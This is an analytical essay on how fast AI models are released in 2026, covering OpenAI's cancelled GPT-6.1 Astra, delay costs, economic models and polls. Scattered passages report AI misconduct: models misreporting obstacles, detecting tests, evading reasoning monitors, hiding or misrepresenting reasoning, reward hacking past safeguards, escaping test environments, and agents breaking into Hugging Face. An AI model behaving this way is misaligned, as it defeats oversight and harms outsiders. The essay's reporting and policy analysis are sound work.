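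OpenAI kept launching other products after it cancelled the new model, including agents that work with little supervision. The day after it announced the cancellation, it added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the original GPT-6 Astra.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reported that it took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, so it seems to have been better at staying within its authority. The two models did about equally well on most other alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

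The new models' reporting on their own work had not improved as much. In two tests, they failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made these omissions much less common. The system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

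One of the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra therefore remained to some degree. This does not prove that OpenAI lowered its standards, because failing to mention a missing file is less serious than deceiving researchers about an unauthorised action, and these comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, not the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. But the greater awareness of testing makes the improvement in workplace tasks harder to trust.

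### What holding back cost

Customers did not have to wait very long for a comparable model in any of these cases.

| Model | Limited release | Wider release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 7 April | 9 June, as Fable 5 with filters |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Promised to subscribers and developers within days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None | None, but GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |

The direct cost of a short delay may be small. OpenAI had annualised revenue of about $40 billion in August. If Astra would have raised that by 10% immediately, a 27-day delay would have cost about $300 million ($40 billion × 0.10 × 27/365), which is less than 1% of a year's revenue. The cost would be higher if many new customers chose Anthropic during the delay and stayed.

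Benchmark rankings suggest that OpenAI lost little ground to competitors by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-6 Astra had set a record of 169. That record stood for more than a month after the cancellation. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, then scored 174, and by 17 November Epoch had reported that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. If OpenAI had launched GPT-6.1 Astra in October, it might have had a larger lead for a few weeks.

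Revenue is harder to interpret. Fortune reported in December, after the delays, that OpenAI's revenue growth was stagnating, but OpenAI's troubles began before the delays. It had missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and by August 2026 Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue. Anthropic's growth also slowed in the third quarter, even though OpenAI was holding Astra back for part of that time. If customers had been waiting to move to whichever company launched first, Anthropic should have benefited.

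There is more direct evidence that safeguards can drive business away. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards kept interrupting them. His users may be more willing than most to switch, since his company gives them an alternative to a single supplier. Anthropic evidently thought the complaint was common enough to address. It said that Fable 5.1 would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and that some users would see about 60% fewer interruptions on cybersecurity questions.

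Anthropic changed another safety rule in the same update. When it launched Fable 5, it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help detect attacks, a practice that some firms' privacy rules may not allow. In September, it offered new protections that it called equivalent to keeping no data. Mowshowitz had named data retention as a possible reason for Anthropic's slower growth. The filters and data rules attached to Fable 5 seem to have caused more lasting friction than the two-month wait for it.

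Several other events make it difficult to isolate the effects of waiting, or to say how much of the waiting was voluntary. The most important was the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which OpenAI's agents carried out during testing. OpenAI said Astra was not involved. But it paused some model development for two weeks after the break-in, according to Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards*, and it tightened its rules for training and testing. Astra would probably have been delayed somewhat even without the Critical rating. Customers who left OpenAI that summer might have done so because of the break-in rather than the wait for Astra.

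Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says that Anthropic and Meta had also reported models getting out of their test environments, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the break-in had changed how AI companies thought about building larger models safely. Managers may have been more willing to wait because their competitors had the same problems.

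The government also influenced these decisions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington, besides suspending Fable 5, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. OpenAI told the White House about the Astra delay in advance. A company that expects the government to block a risky launch gives up less by delaying it voluntarily.

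Computing capacity was also limited. Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once the company had enough chips. Anthropic might not have been able to serve everyone who wanted Mythos in April. If so, the restriction cost it fewer sales than demand would suggest.

OpenAI could use its phased launch to estimate part of what a delay costs it. It could compare how spending on its products changed after 3 September among organisations in Daybreak Access and among similar organisations that had to wait. A difference that lasted after everyone had access would suggest that even a short wait loses customers. Because the wait lasted only days, OpenAI would learn little about the effect of holding a model back for months.

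### Models that stay inside the company

Longer restrictions may be coming. In November 2026, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, which is a lot for a news story but doesn't show what share of the staff holds this view.

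The sources said researchers had found the models difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. One reason is reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests. A more capable model is better at finding ways to earn the reward without doing what its developers wanted, including by getting around safeguards. The other reason is that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

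Some staff thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. People at both OpenAI and Anthropic were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

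A company can use a model internally while withholding it from customers. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos on 24 February, six weeks before the Glasswing partners did and 15 weeks before the public got Fable 5. Before giving staff access, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, the first time it had done such a check before widespread internal use.

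Staff can also use these models far more intensively than customers can. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a research run at Anthropic in which an unreleased model produced 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. He estimates that a customer who used a $200-a-month subscription to its limit would get about 3 million tokens from a weaker model in the same time.

Customers have almost no influence over how developers use unreleased models. They can't reject a model they haven't been offered or report its faults. Such a model can still harm outsiders. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face break-in, so the victims were exposed before any customer could decide whether to use the models.

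Demand could still encourage companies to build such models. Mills describes a proposal in which a company would keep its strongest model to itself and give outsiders access through products for business, science and maths. Customers would then pay for the work of a model they couldn't test themselves, and the company could keep improving and using it without setting a release date.

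## Is demand a sound guide to the speed of deployment? The economic argument

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, although many customers would probably have welcomed a more capable model. Anyone who thinks demand should set the pace of deployment will want a good reason for that decision. Economists have strong arguments for letting buyers decide, but these depend on conditions that AI models don't always meet.

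### Why demand deserves weight

Users know their own needs better than a manager or an official does. A nurse who uses a chatbot to reword letters to patients knows how long the letters used to take her, how often the chatbot makes mistakes and how easily she can spot them. Nobody could collect such details from hundreds of millions of people, but each of them can use what they know when deciding whether to try a new model.

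Delay also hurts people, though it is hard to say whom. If a better model would have helped a man find the right treatment in March, a release in May may come too late for him, and he will probably never know that an earlier release would have helped.

Using a model also reveals faults that tests miss. Users quickly noticed GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI's tests had missed, and Amazon's researchers found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release.

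### What AI is worth to American users

Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates it for AI chatbots in the United States. The researchers surveyed 1,491 users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for one sum of money, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.

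A logit model then estimated the share of users who would accept a payment of p dollars:

share accepting = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b ln p)).

The median value is the payment that half of users would accept. The average value is the area under the curve showing the share of users who would refuse each payment, up to $500.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user per month | $98 | $124.50 |
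| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The last row is the average value times the number of users times 12. The average is much higher than the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. In 2026, 12% would not give up AI for a month even for $500, while half would have done so for about the price of lunch. The medians are also less certain than they look, since the paper gives the 2025 median as $2.27 elsewhere.

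The questions were hypothetical, and people who answer online surveys may like AI more than most. Even so, the surplus is many times the $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite for these tools in 2025. They also mention an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators captured only about 3% of the social returns from major advances in the late twentieth century. A company that receives so little of the benefit could release a product too late as well as too early.

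But $172 billion is the value of having AI tools instead of none. When a company delays a new model, its users still have the old one. The average value per user rose by $26.50 in eight months, or about $3.30 for each month of progress. Some of that rise came from people finding new uses for the tools. Even if better models caused all of it, delaying a month's progress by one month would have cost 115 million users about $380 million, compared with $14 billion for taking all AI tools away for that month.

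Users would probably lose less if only one company delayed, because they could turn to a rival. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Some people would lose much more than average, however. Regular users' median value was $36.90 a month higher than that of infrequent users, after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

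### When strangers bear the risk

The survey left out harm and benefits to everyone except users. An invented example shows how much this can matter. A company can release a model now or test it for two more months. Releasing it now gives 10 million users a benefit worth $40 a month each, or $800 million over the two months. The model's mistakes cost the same users $100 million, so they gain $700 million overall and want the model now.

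The early release also adds a 1% chance of a $100 billion harm to other people, perhaps through an attack on hospitals and banks. The expected harm is 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion. Society as a whole loses $300 million in expectation, although every user may have made a sensible choice.

| Added chance of the harm | Expected harm to others | Overall result of early release |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $100 million | $600 million gain |
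| 0.7% | $700 million | No gain or loss |
| 1% | $1 billion | $300 million loss |
| 2% | $2 billion | $1.3 billion loss |

Early release is right if the added chance is below 0.7%. Demand doesn't show which row is correct, because users gain $700 million in every row.

Economists call the harm to strangers an externality. It is a standard cause of market failure, in which people's free choices leave society worse off than it could be. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that competition can add to the problem. Even managers who care about strangers may hurry to keep up with less cautious rivals.

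A defender of markets can reply that the law should make the company pay for the harm. The company would then have to add the expected harm, $100 per user, to its price. Users gain only $70 each, so they would refuse to pay, and the company would wait. Demand would then be a sound guide to when to deploy. Business customers already apply this kind of pressure when a model's accidents lead to fines or lost sales for them.

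Liability works less well for very large harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. If the company in the example owns $20 billion, a $100 billion disaster would bankrupt it but cost it only $20 billion. With a 1% chance of disaster, its expected loss is $200 million. That is less than the $700 million that users gain, so the company could charge them enough to cover its own risk and still launch early.

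Another reply is that a release can also benefit non-users. If the model helped software makers fix flaws, and this saved non-users $400 million, early release would be the right choice, with an overall gain of $100 million. Delay is also worthwhile only if it reduces the danger enough. Two months of testing that lowered the chance of disaster by only 0.2 percentage points would prevent $200 million in expected harm but cost users $700 million.

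### Risks that users can't see

Users protect themselves only against dangers they know about. Suppose their own losses in the example are $900 million and they don't know it. They will still ask for the model now, although it leaves them $100 million worse off, not counting the harm to strangers.

People may also overreact to a risk they know about only vaguely. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested how 610 people respond to a possible data leak. Participants could choose an ordinary basket of products or a more valuable one that AI had personalised. For some, choosing the personalised basket might leak their data to an algorithm that would use it to charge them more later. Others faced a random surcharge that cost the same on average but involved no leak.

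When participants knew that the chance of the extra cost was 30%, about half chose the AI, whether the cost would come from a leak or a surcharge. Among other participants, who were told only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, significantly fewer chose the AI when the danger was a leak. Vague risks can therefore make people too cautious, and a company that hides its test results may lose customers who would have accepted the real risk.

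The obvious remedy is better information. Participants in this experiment offered more than the theoretically best price for a label showing whether an AI system handled data safely, which suggests demand for such labels. In the used-car-style experiment on AI quality described earlier, people also chose better systems once they could see each one's accuracy. If independent testers published reliable results, demand could deal with many of the risks that users bear themselves.

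But labels can be wrong. Erlei and colleagues cite gaps between the privacy labels in Apple's App Store and what the apps did. A label also can't cover a danger that nobody has discovered.

### Choices people would rather make together

A person can understand a product, harm nobody directly, and still wish it did not exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied this problem among more than 1,000 American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. They measured how much the students valued four weeks of access in three situations, using real payments to encourage honest answers.

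| Average value of access to current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student leaves | $55 | $47 |
| The student leaves after other participants were also paid to leave | $39 | $37 |
| All participants at the university leave together | −$24 | −$6 |

The usual measure of consumer surplus is the amount a student would have to receive to leave TikTok while everyone else stayed, which averaged $55. But the same students would have paid $24 for all participants to leave together. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have been better off without the product.

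The researchers call this a product market trap, in which a person is better off using the product than being the only one without it, but would be better off still if nobody had it. For TikTok, the gap between the two measures is $55 + $24 = $79, which is roughly what the average user would lose, in dollar terms, by being left out. The students still valued map apps when the researchers asked about everyone giving those up, so they did not simply dislike technology.

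Fear of missing out was the most common reason students gave for using a platform they wished did not exist, according to *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a summary by the same researchers. Some students mentioned addiction, which is a different problem. An app timer may help someone who regrets spending three hours a day on TikTok, but it won't help someone who fears that her friends will make plans without her.

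Something similar may be happening with AI in education. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription worth $60 for their child. One in 100 participants received either the subscription or money, depending on their answers. Parents were willing to pay over 60% more when 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI than when 20% did.

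In the main experiment, with 993 parents, about half also read about a study in which students who had unrestricted access to AI later did nearly 20% worse on a quantitative reasoning test taken without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on learning but were still willing to pay about as much as the others. However, 57% of them said they would prefer that no students could use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents.

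Parents might have paid more because they took AI's popularity as a sign of quality. If so, they should have become less keen on a ban as more teenagers used AI, but further experiments found no such change. When the researchers asked parents why they allowed AI despite wanting a ban, about 20% said their child might fall behind, which was the most common type of answer.

These results weaken the case for using demand as a guide because they show that better information won't always fix a bad choice. They also cast doubt on part of the $172 billion estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people to imagine giving up AI while everyone else kept it, and nearly half of their respondents used it for work. Some of those people may value AI partly because their colleagues have it.

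There are good replies to this objection too. Most parents who had not read about the risk did not want a ban, and parents gave up nothing by supporting one. A better product may also work better than a delay. Bursztyn and colleagues mention earlier research in which an AI tutor that guided students towards answers did little or no harm to their later results. Someone who uses AI to plan meals is not competing with anyone, so that use is probably more like using a map app than using TikTok.

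One result directly concerns the pace of releases, though for phones. In an early version of the social media research, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) reported that 91% of iPhone owners would prefer Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. The question was hypothetical and left out what buyers would give up by waiting. AI subscribers also usually get a new model without buying anything, so they have less reason to resent frequent releases. Still, the answers show that people can keep buying new versions of a product while wishing they came out less often.

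### Waiting in case of disaster

If customers dislike a new model, its maker can usually bring back the old one, but some harm is harder to reverse. A company can't recall a model that people have downloaded, and a school that has rebuilt its teaching around AI may not be able to return to its old methods. When a mistake would be permanent, waiting has an extra benefit because people may learn something that changes their decision.

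Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built a model to calculate how long society should wait. Every industry starts with an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an event the two economists call a disaster. If that happens, some industries won't be able to switch back. An industry should adopt the new technology when

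extra output now > μ × λ × η × the value of everything it would lose.

Here μ is the chance that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the industry would be stuck with the new technology. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one, so μ falls and more industries should switch to it.

In their illustration, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and it would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the industries using the technology would be stuck. The table applies their rule to an industry where the damage would be three times the value of its output. The last two columns are shares of the industry's annual output with the old technology.

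| Years since the start | Chance a disaster is still coming | Gain from switching | Expected loss from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 96% |
| 20 | 8% | 13% | 44% |
| 40 | 3% | 27% | 19% |

This industry should switch after about 35 years. Industries with less at stake should go first, and full adoption takes about 40 years.

A private firm would adopt too early because it makes the same comparison but counts only the damage it would suffer itself. If the firms in this industry would bear damage of about 1.7 times their output instead of 3 times, they would switch after roughly 27 years. Industries can also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman mention that AI disinformation on social media could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms, so an industry that ought to wait longest might adopt first.

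Their most surprising result is that society can have reason to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster. When the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and because the expected future gains are so large, society loses relatively little by waiting a few more years.

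However, the size of this effect depends heavily on the model's discount rate, ρ. A yearly loss that grows at rate g is worth 1 / (ρ − g) times its first-year amount. With a discount rate of 4%, that is about 71 times at 2.6% growth and 500 times at 3.8%. The result also reverses when the possible damage is smaller than the industry's output, so that faster growth justifies faster adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution in interpreting their conclusions. Their model covers whole industries over decades, so it can't show whether OpenAI should have launched Astra in August or September. It also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate however much they use the technology. If that assumption is wrong, they may learn very little by waiting.

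### Learning by using

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. In his model, society decides how widely to use AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of noticing the harm in the first period equals the share of possible uses for which AI has been adopted, so society learns nothing if AI isn't used.

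Suppose, with invented numbers, that full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period. There is a 30% chance that AI is harmful, in which case it also causes damage of 4. Benefits in the second period count for 90% as much as those in the first.

Using AI in the first period gives 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2 on average, so a planner who ignored learning would reject it. But full use also reveals whether AI is harmful. If it is, society stops. If it isn't, which has a chance of 70%, society gains 0.9 × 1 from the second period. The total is −0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.43, so it is worth accepting an expected loss at first to find out. In general, full use is right when the chance of harm is below

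(1 + r)b / (d + rb),

where b is the benefit, d the damage and r the weight on the second period. With these numbers, the limit is about 39%, compared with 25% if nobody learned anything.

That calculation assumes society can stop using AI. If it can't, full use at a 30% chance of harm gives −0.2 in the first period and −0.18 in the second. The table shows how much society should use AI in the first period.

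| Chance that AI is harmful | If society can stop later | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full use | 69% of full use |
| 26% | Full use | 47% of full use |
| 30% | Full use | None |

Whether faster release helps therefore depends on how people discover harm and whether they can undo it. Gans calls it "lab learning" when researchers can discover the harm without releasing the product, as they often can with a drug, so society doesn't need a release to learn about it. Lab tests are less useful when the harm depends on how people behave. A test can show that a chatbot writes good essays, but not how students will study once they all have it.

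Gans's argument for release fits some cases from 2025 and 2026 but not others. It fits GPT-4o's flattery, because people noticed the problem by using the model and OpenAI could withdraw the April update within days. Withdrawing it did not undo any harm already caused, however. Anthropic would have learned less from a general release of Claude Mythos, because it had discovered the model's hacking skills beforehand. The risk would also have been greater, because nobody can reverse the theft of a hospital's records.

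A company also doesn't always need a full launch to learn from use. If a model fails badly once in 10,000 sessions, and 10,000 people each use it three times a day, the company can expect three failures on the first day. A wide release is more useful for finding problems that appear only when nearly everyone has the product, such as changes in how schools set homework.

*Too fast to adjust* (2026) compares the gains from adopting AI sooner with the costs of displacing people faster than the economy can adjust. At least one slower pace is better than instant adoption when the technology's gains are below a certain threshold, but no slower pace is better when they are above it.

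### Growth against extinction

Some researchers worry that advanced AI could kill everyone. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much of that risk would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, using AI raises income by g each year, but with a yearly chance δ of human extinction. Society should continue as long as

δ × v ≤ g,

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States today, since people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000.

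If AI brings growth of 10% and a 1% yearly risk of death, and the value of life relative to income, v, is 6, then the cost is 0.01 × 6 = 6%. This is less than the 10% gain, so society should use AI. But v rises as people get richer, because their lives become more valuable to them compared with further income. Society should stop when v reaches 10, because the cost then equals the gain.

How long society should continue depends on how much people enjoy extra income when they are already well off. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, society should continue for 40 years. Income would rise 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction would be about one in three. If well-being instead levels off as income grows, as economists often assume, society should stop after four and a half years. Income would be 57% higher, and the total risk would be about 4%.

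At a yearly risk of 2%, the cost is 12% and society should not use AI at all, whichever assumption is right. Jones says his risk figures are "completely made up", so no one can use the model to decide whether to stop. But it shows that the difference between a yearly risk of 1% and 2% can matter more than any estimate of consumer surplus.

In a second version of the model, extinction is a one-time risk that society takes when it adopts AI. If AI only raises growth to 10%, and well-being levels off, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit rises to 29%. It rises because people who already have plenty of money gain little from having more, but still gain a lot from more years of life.

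Jones notes that he left out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. That omission matters a great deal for release dates, because if a year's delay cut the one-time risk from 4% to 1%, waiting could be right even though 4% is below the limit. His model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people would consider extinction worse.

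People don't weigh economic growth against the risk of extinction when they pick a chatbot. One subscription has almost no effect on that risk, so a subscriber has no reason to consider it, however much she values her life. Even the result of a vote might not suit everyone, because people with low incomes have more to gain from growth and may accept more risk.

### Which decisions demand can settle

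Demand is a good guide to the speed of deployment when users can see the consequences, bear them and change their minds, but it is a poor guide to how much danger a company may impose on people who never chose the product.

| Decision | Can demand settle it? |
|---|---|
| Whether to launch a faster or cheaper version of a model with no new dangers | Yes. Users can compare it with the old one and go back. |
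| Whether to release an agent that sometimes makes mistakes in its user's own files | Largely, if the company reports how often this happens and users can limit the damage. |
| Whether teenagers should have unrestricted AI for schoolwork | Not alone. Parents may buy it mainly because other parents do. |
| Whether to give everyone a model that is unusually good at hacking | No. Most of the victims would be strangers. |
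| Whether to let people download a model that could help someone make a biological weapon | No. The harm could fall on anyone, and nobody could recall the model. |

Many launches involve several of these decisions at once. With Claude Fable 5, demand could reasonably influence how soon Anthropic offered the model's ordinary abilities, but not how much risk other people should bear from its hacking skills.

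Even when demand can't settle a decision, it helps show what waiting costs. In the early-release example, someone who looked only at the $100 billion harm would delay the model however unlikely that harm was. If early release raised the chance of harm by 0.1%, the delay would cost users $700 million to prevent an expected harm of $100 million.

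## Setting the pace by other means: public opinion, company policies and waiting periods

Voters could decide how much danger strangers should face from AI by electing governments that regulate it. Companies can set their own limits or ask for laws that bind their competitors too.

### What people say about the pace of AI

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that in a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow, and 16% weren't sure. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71% said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

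Pew didn't mention anything respondents might lose if AI slowed down, but Gallup did in 2025. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep its safety and data-security rules for AI, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Another 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules.

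Gallup's 80% is hard to interpret because the question combined safety with data security. Someone worried only about her own medical records could give the same answer as someone worried about attacks on hospitals. Gallup also didn't ask which rules people wanted. In addition, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so many people seem to want both the rules and the lead. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that registered voters still favoured rules when the questions raised the possibility of losing that lead.

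In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies, and included a counterargument to regulation. The table combines results from two of the institute's 2026 publications, *The AI Safety Majority* and the longer *AI Safety Majority Report*.

| Choice | More popular option | Other option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% | 8% |
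| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | Standards, 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% | 17% |
| Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models | Required, 65% | 22% |

An advocacy group has a reason to word such questions in its favor. But the second row suggests that people weren't just picking the most cautious answer, since most rejected a ban when offered standards instead.

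People who want AI regulated don't necessarily trust the government to do it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of 1,330 adult citizens thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Yet in Pew's survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to do it effectively, and 59% lacked confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly. In Gallup's survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, compared with 48% who wanted the government to do it and 37% who wanted each company to test its own.

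### Using the newest model while wanting a slower pace

Pew found that 49% of adults use chatbots, so some of the 63% who said AI is advancing "too quickly" must be users. Even if all 51% who don't use chatbots gave that answer, the remaining 12% of adults who gave it must be users. That is at least 24% of users (12/49), and the real share is probably higher. At most about 4% of users (2/49) can have said AI was advancing too slowly.

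A Fox News poll of voters gives a similar minimum. In that poll, 48% used AI at least monthly and 63% were extremely or very worried about it, so at least 23% of monthly users were that worried.

Users may still be more relaxed about AI than other people. In Gallup's survey, 46% of AI users trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair decisions, compared with 31% of all adults. People who trusted AI were also more likely to favour fast development. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, but age is a poor substitute for a direct comparison of users and non-users because survey results on age conflict. Pew found that adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society, while the AI Policy Institute found that concern rose with age, from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those 65 and older.

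Someone can use the newest model and vote for a slower pace without contradicting herself. Suppose a freelance translator pays $20 a month for Claude because her competitors use AI and clients expect quick work. If she cancels, she may lose clients. Anthropic loses $240 a year, about four billionths of its annualised revenue in August 2026, and releases its next model on the same day it would have anyway. A law that slowed AI releases would affect her competitors' tools as well as hers. Her situation resembles the collective traps that economists found among TikTok users, many of whom kept using the app while wishing it did not exist.

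She may also simply like the model she has and be in no hurry for the next one.

In all these surveys, people could say that AI should slow down without giving anything up. The phrase "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" mentions a drawback, but nobody who agreed had to experience it. The questions also didn't say how much slower, so someone who would accept a month's delay could give the same answer as someone who would accept ten years.

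Brynjolfsson and colleagues' figures for the value of AI tools rose by about $3.30 per user for each month of progress, so using AI that is six months behind would cost the average user roughly $20 a month. The median rose more slowly, which suggests a cost of about $6 a month for a more typical user. Pollsters could tell people these amounts and ask whether they would still want to wait. They could also ask whether AI would change how people vote, since politicians can ignore a view that 80% of people hold if few act on it.

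But the same objection applies to buying. When the translator renews her subscription, she isn't giving anything up for faster AI development, because her $20 has almost no effect on the pace. Her purchase shows that she wants the product, but not whether she would choose a faster or slower pace for everyone. The polls, though weak, come closer to measuring that preference.

### When a rival releases first

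In Gallup's survey, only 16% of people said each company should be allowed to make its own rules. Safety frameworks largely work this way. As The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) explains, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each choose which dangers to test for, judge their own compliance and can revise their own policies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. In the April 2025 version, the company also considered what it would do if a competitor were less careful. If another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to take four steps:

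- confirm that the risks had really changed
- announce the adjustment publicly
- check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's

Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99% of attempts to get help with a serious cyberattack, and a rival launches an equally capable model that stops only 50%. OpenAI could then relax its filters to stop 80% and still be more careful than the rival.

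There is a reasonable argument for loosening OpenAI's strict filters. They prevent less harm now that criminals can use the other model, but they still block legitimate users. Hugging Face's investigators, for example, turned to a Chinese model when American ones refused to analyse an attack.

Managers also have a reason to relax the filters because customers may leave for the less restricted model. The four steps don't mention lost customers, but OpenAI itself decides whether the risks have changed and whether relaxing its safeguards would add much danger. Fear of losing business gives managers a motive to decide in favor of relaxing them. The pressure can therefore affect a safety rule before any customers leave. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

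The third step also has a gap. If four companies each add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, each can call its own addition small, though together they add 0.4 points. Companies with identical clauses would not trigger each other's, because each would wait for another to release a poorly protected model first. But one careless developer could allow all the others to relax their safeguards.

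The clause has some advantages over an absolute promise. OpenAI would have to announce the change, whereas a company might quietly break a promise that had become too hard to keep. A rival also gains less by cutting safeguards if it expects others to do the same. And competition doesn't always lead companies to weaken their safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that summer it slowed GPT-6 Astra under the framework even though competitors were selling strong models.

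Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is now in its third version. It has had real effects, such as the stronger safeguards Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution. But a company that can rewrite its policy can respond to a rival by changing the thresholds, even without a special clause that allows it to respond.

### Amodei asks for common rules

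Dario Amodei has long hoped that AI companies would compete to be safer, in what he calls a "race to the top" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how this is supposed to work. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media "sometimes" have a similar effect.

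The clearest example in Amodei's account is pressure from job candidates rather than users. This makes sense because an engineer choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI can ask detailed questions about their safety work, while a customer mostly sees the finished chatbot.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but worries that candidates will praise a practice to seem like a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how important the practice is. His more basic objection is that the strategy works best if Anthropic is ahead, and trying to stay ahead encourages everyone to build more powerful AI faster. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think the higher standards are worth the faster race.

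In September 2026, Amodei wrote that companies also had to slow down. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was that the break-in at Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could attack targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

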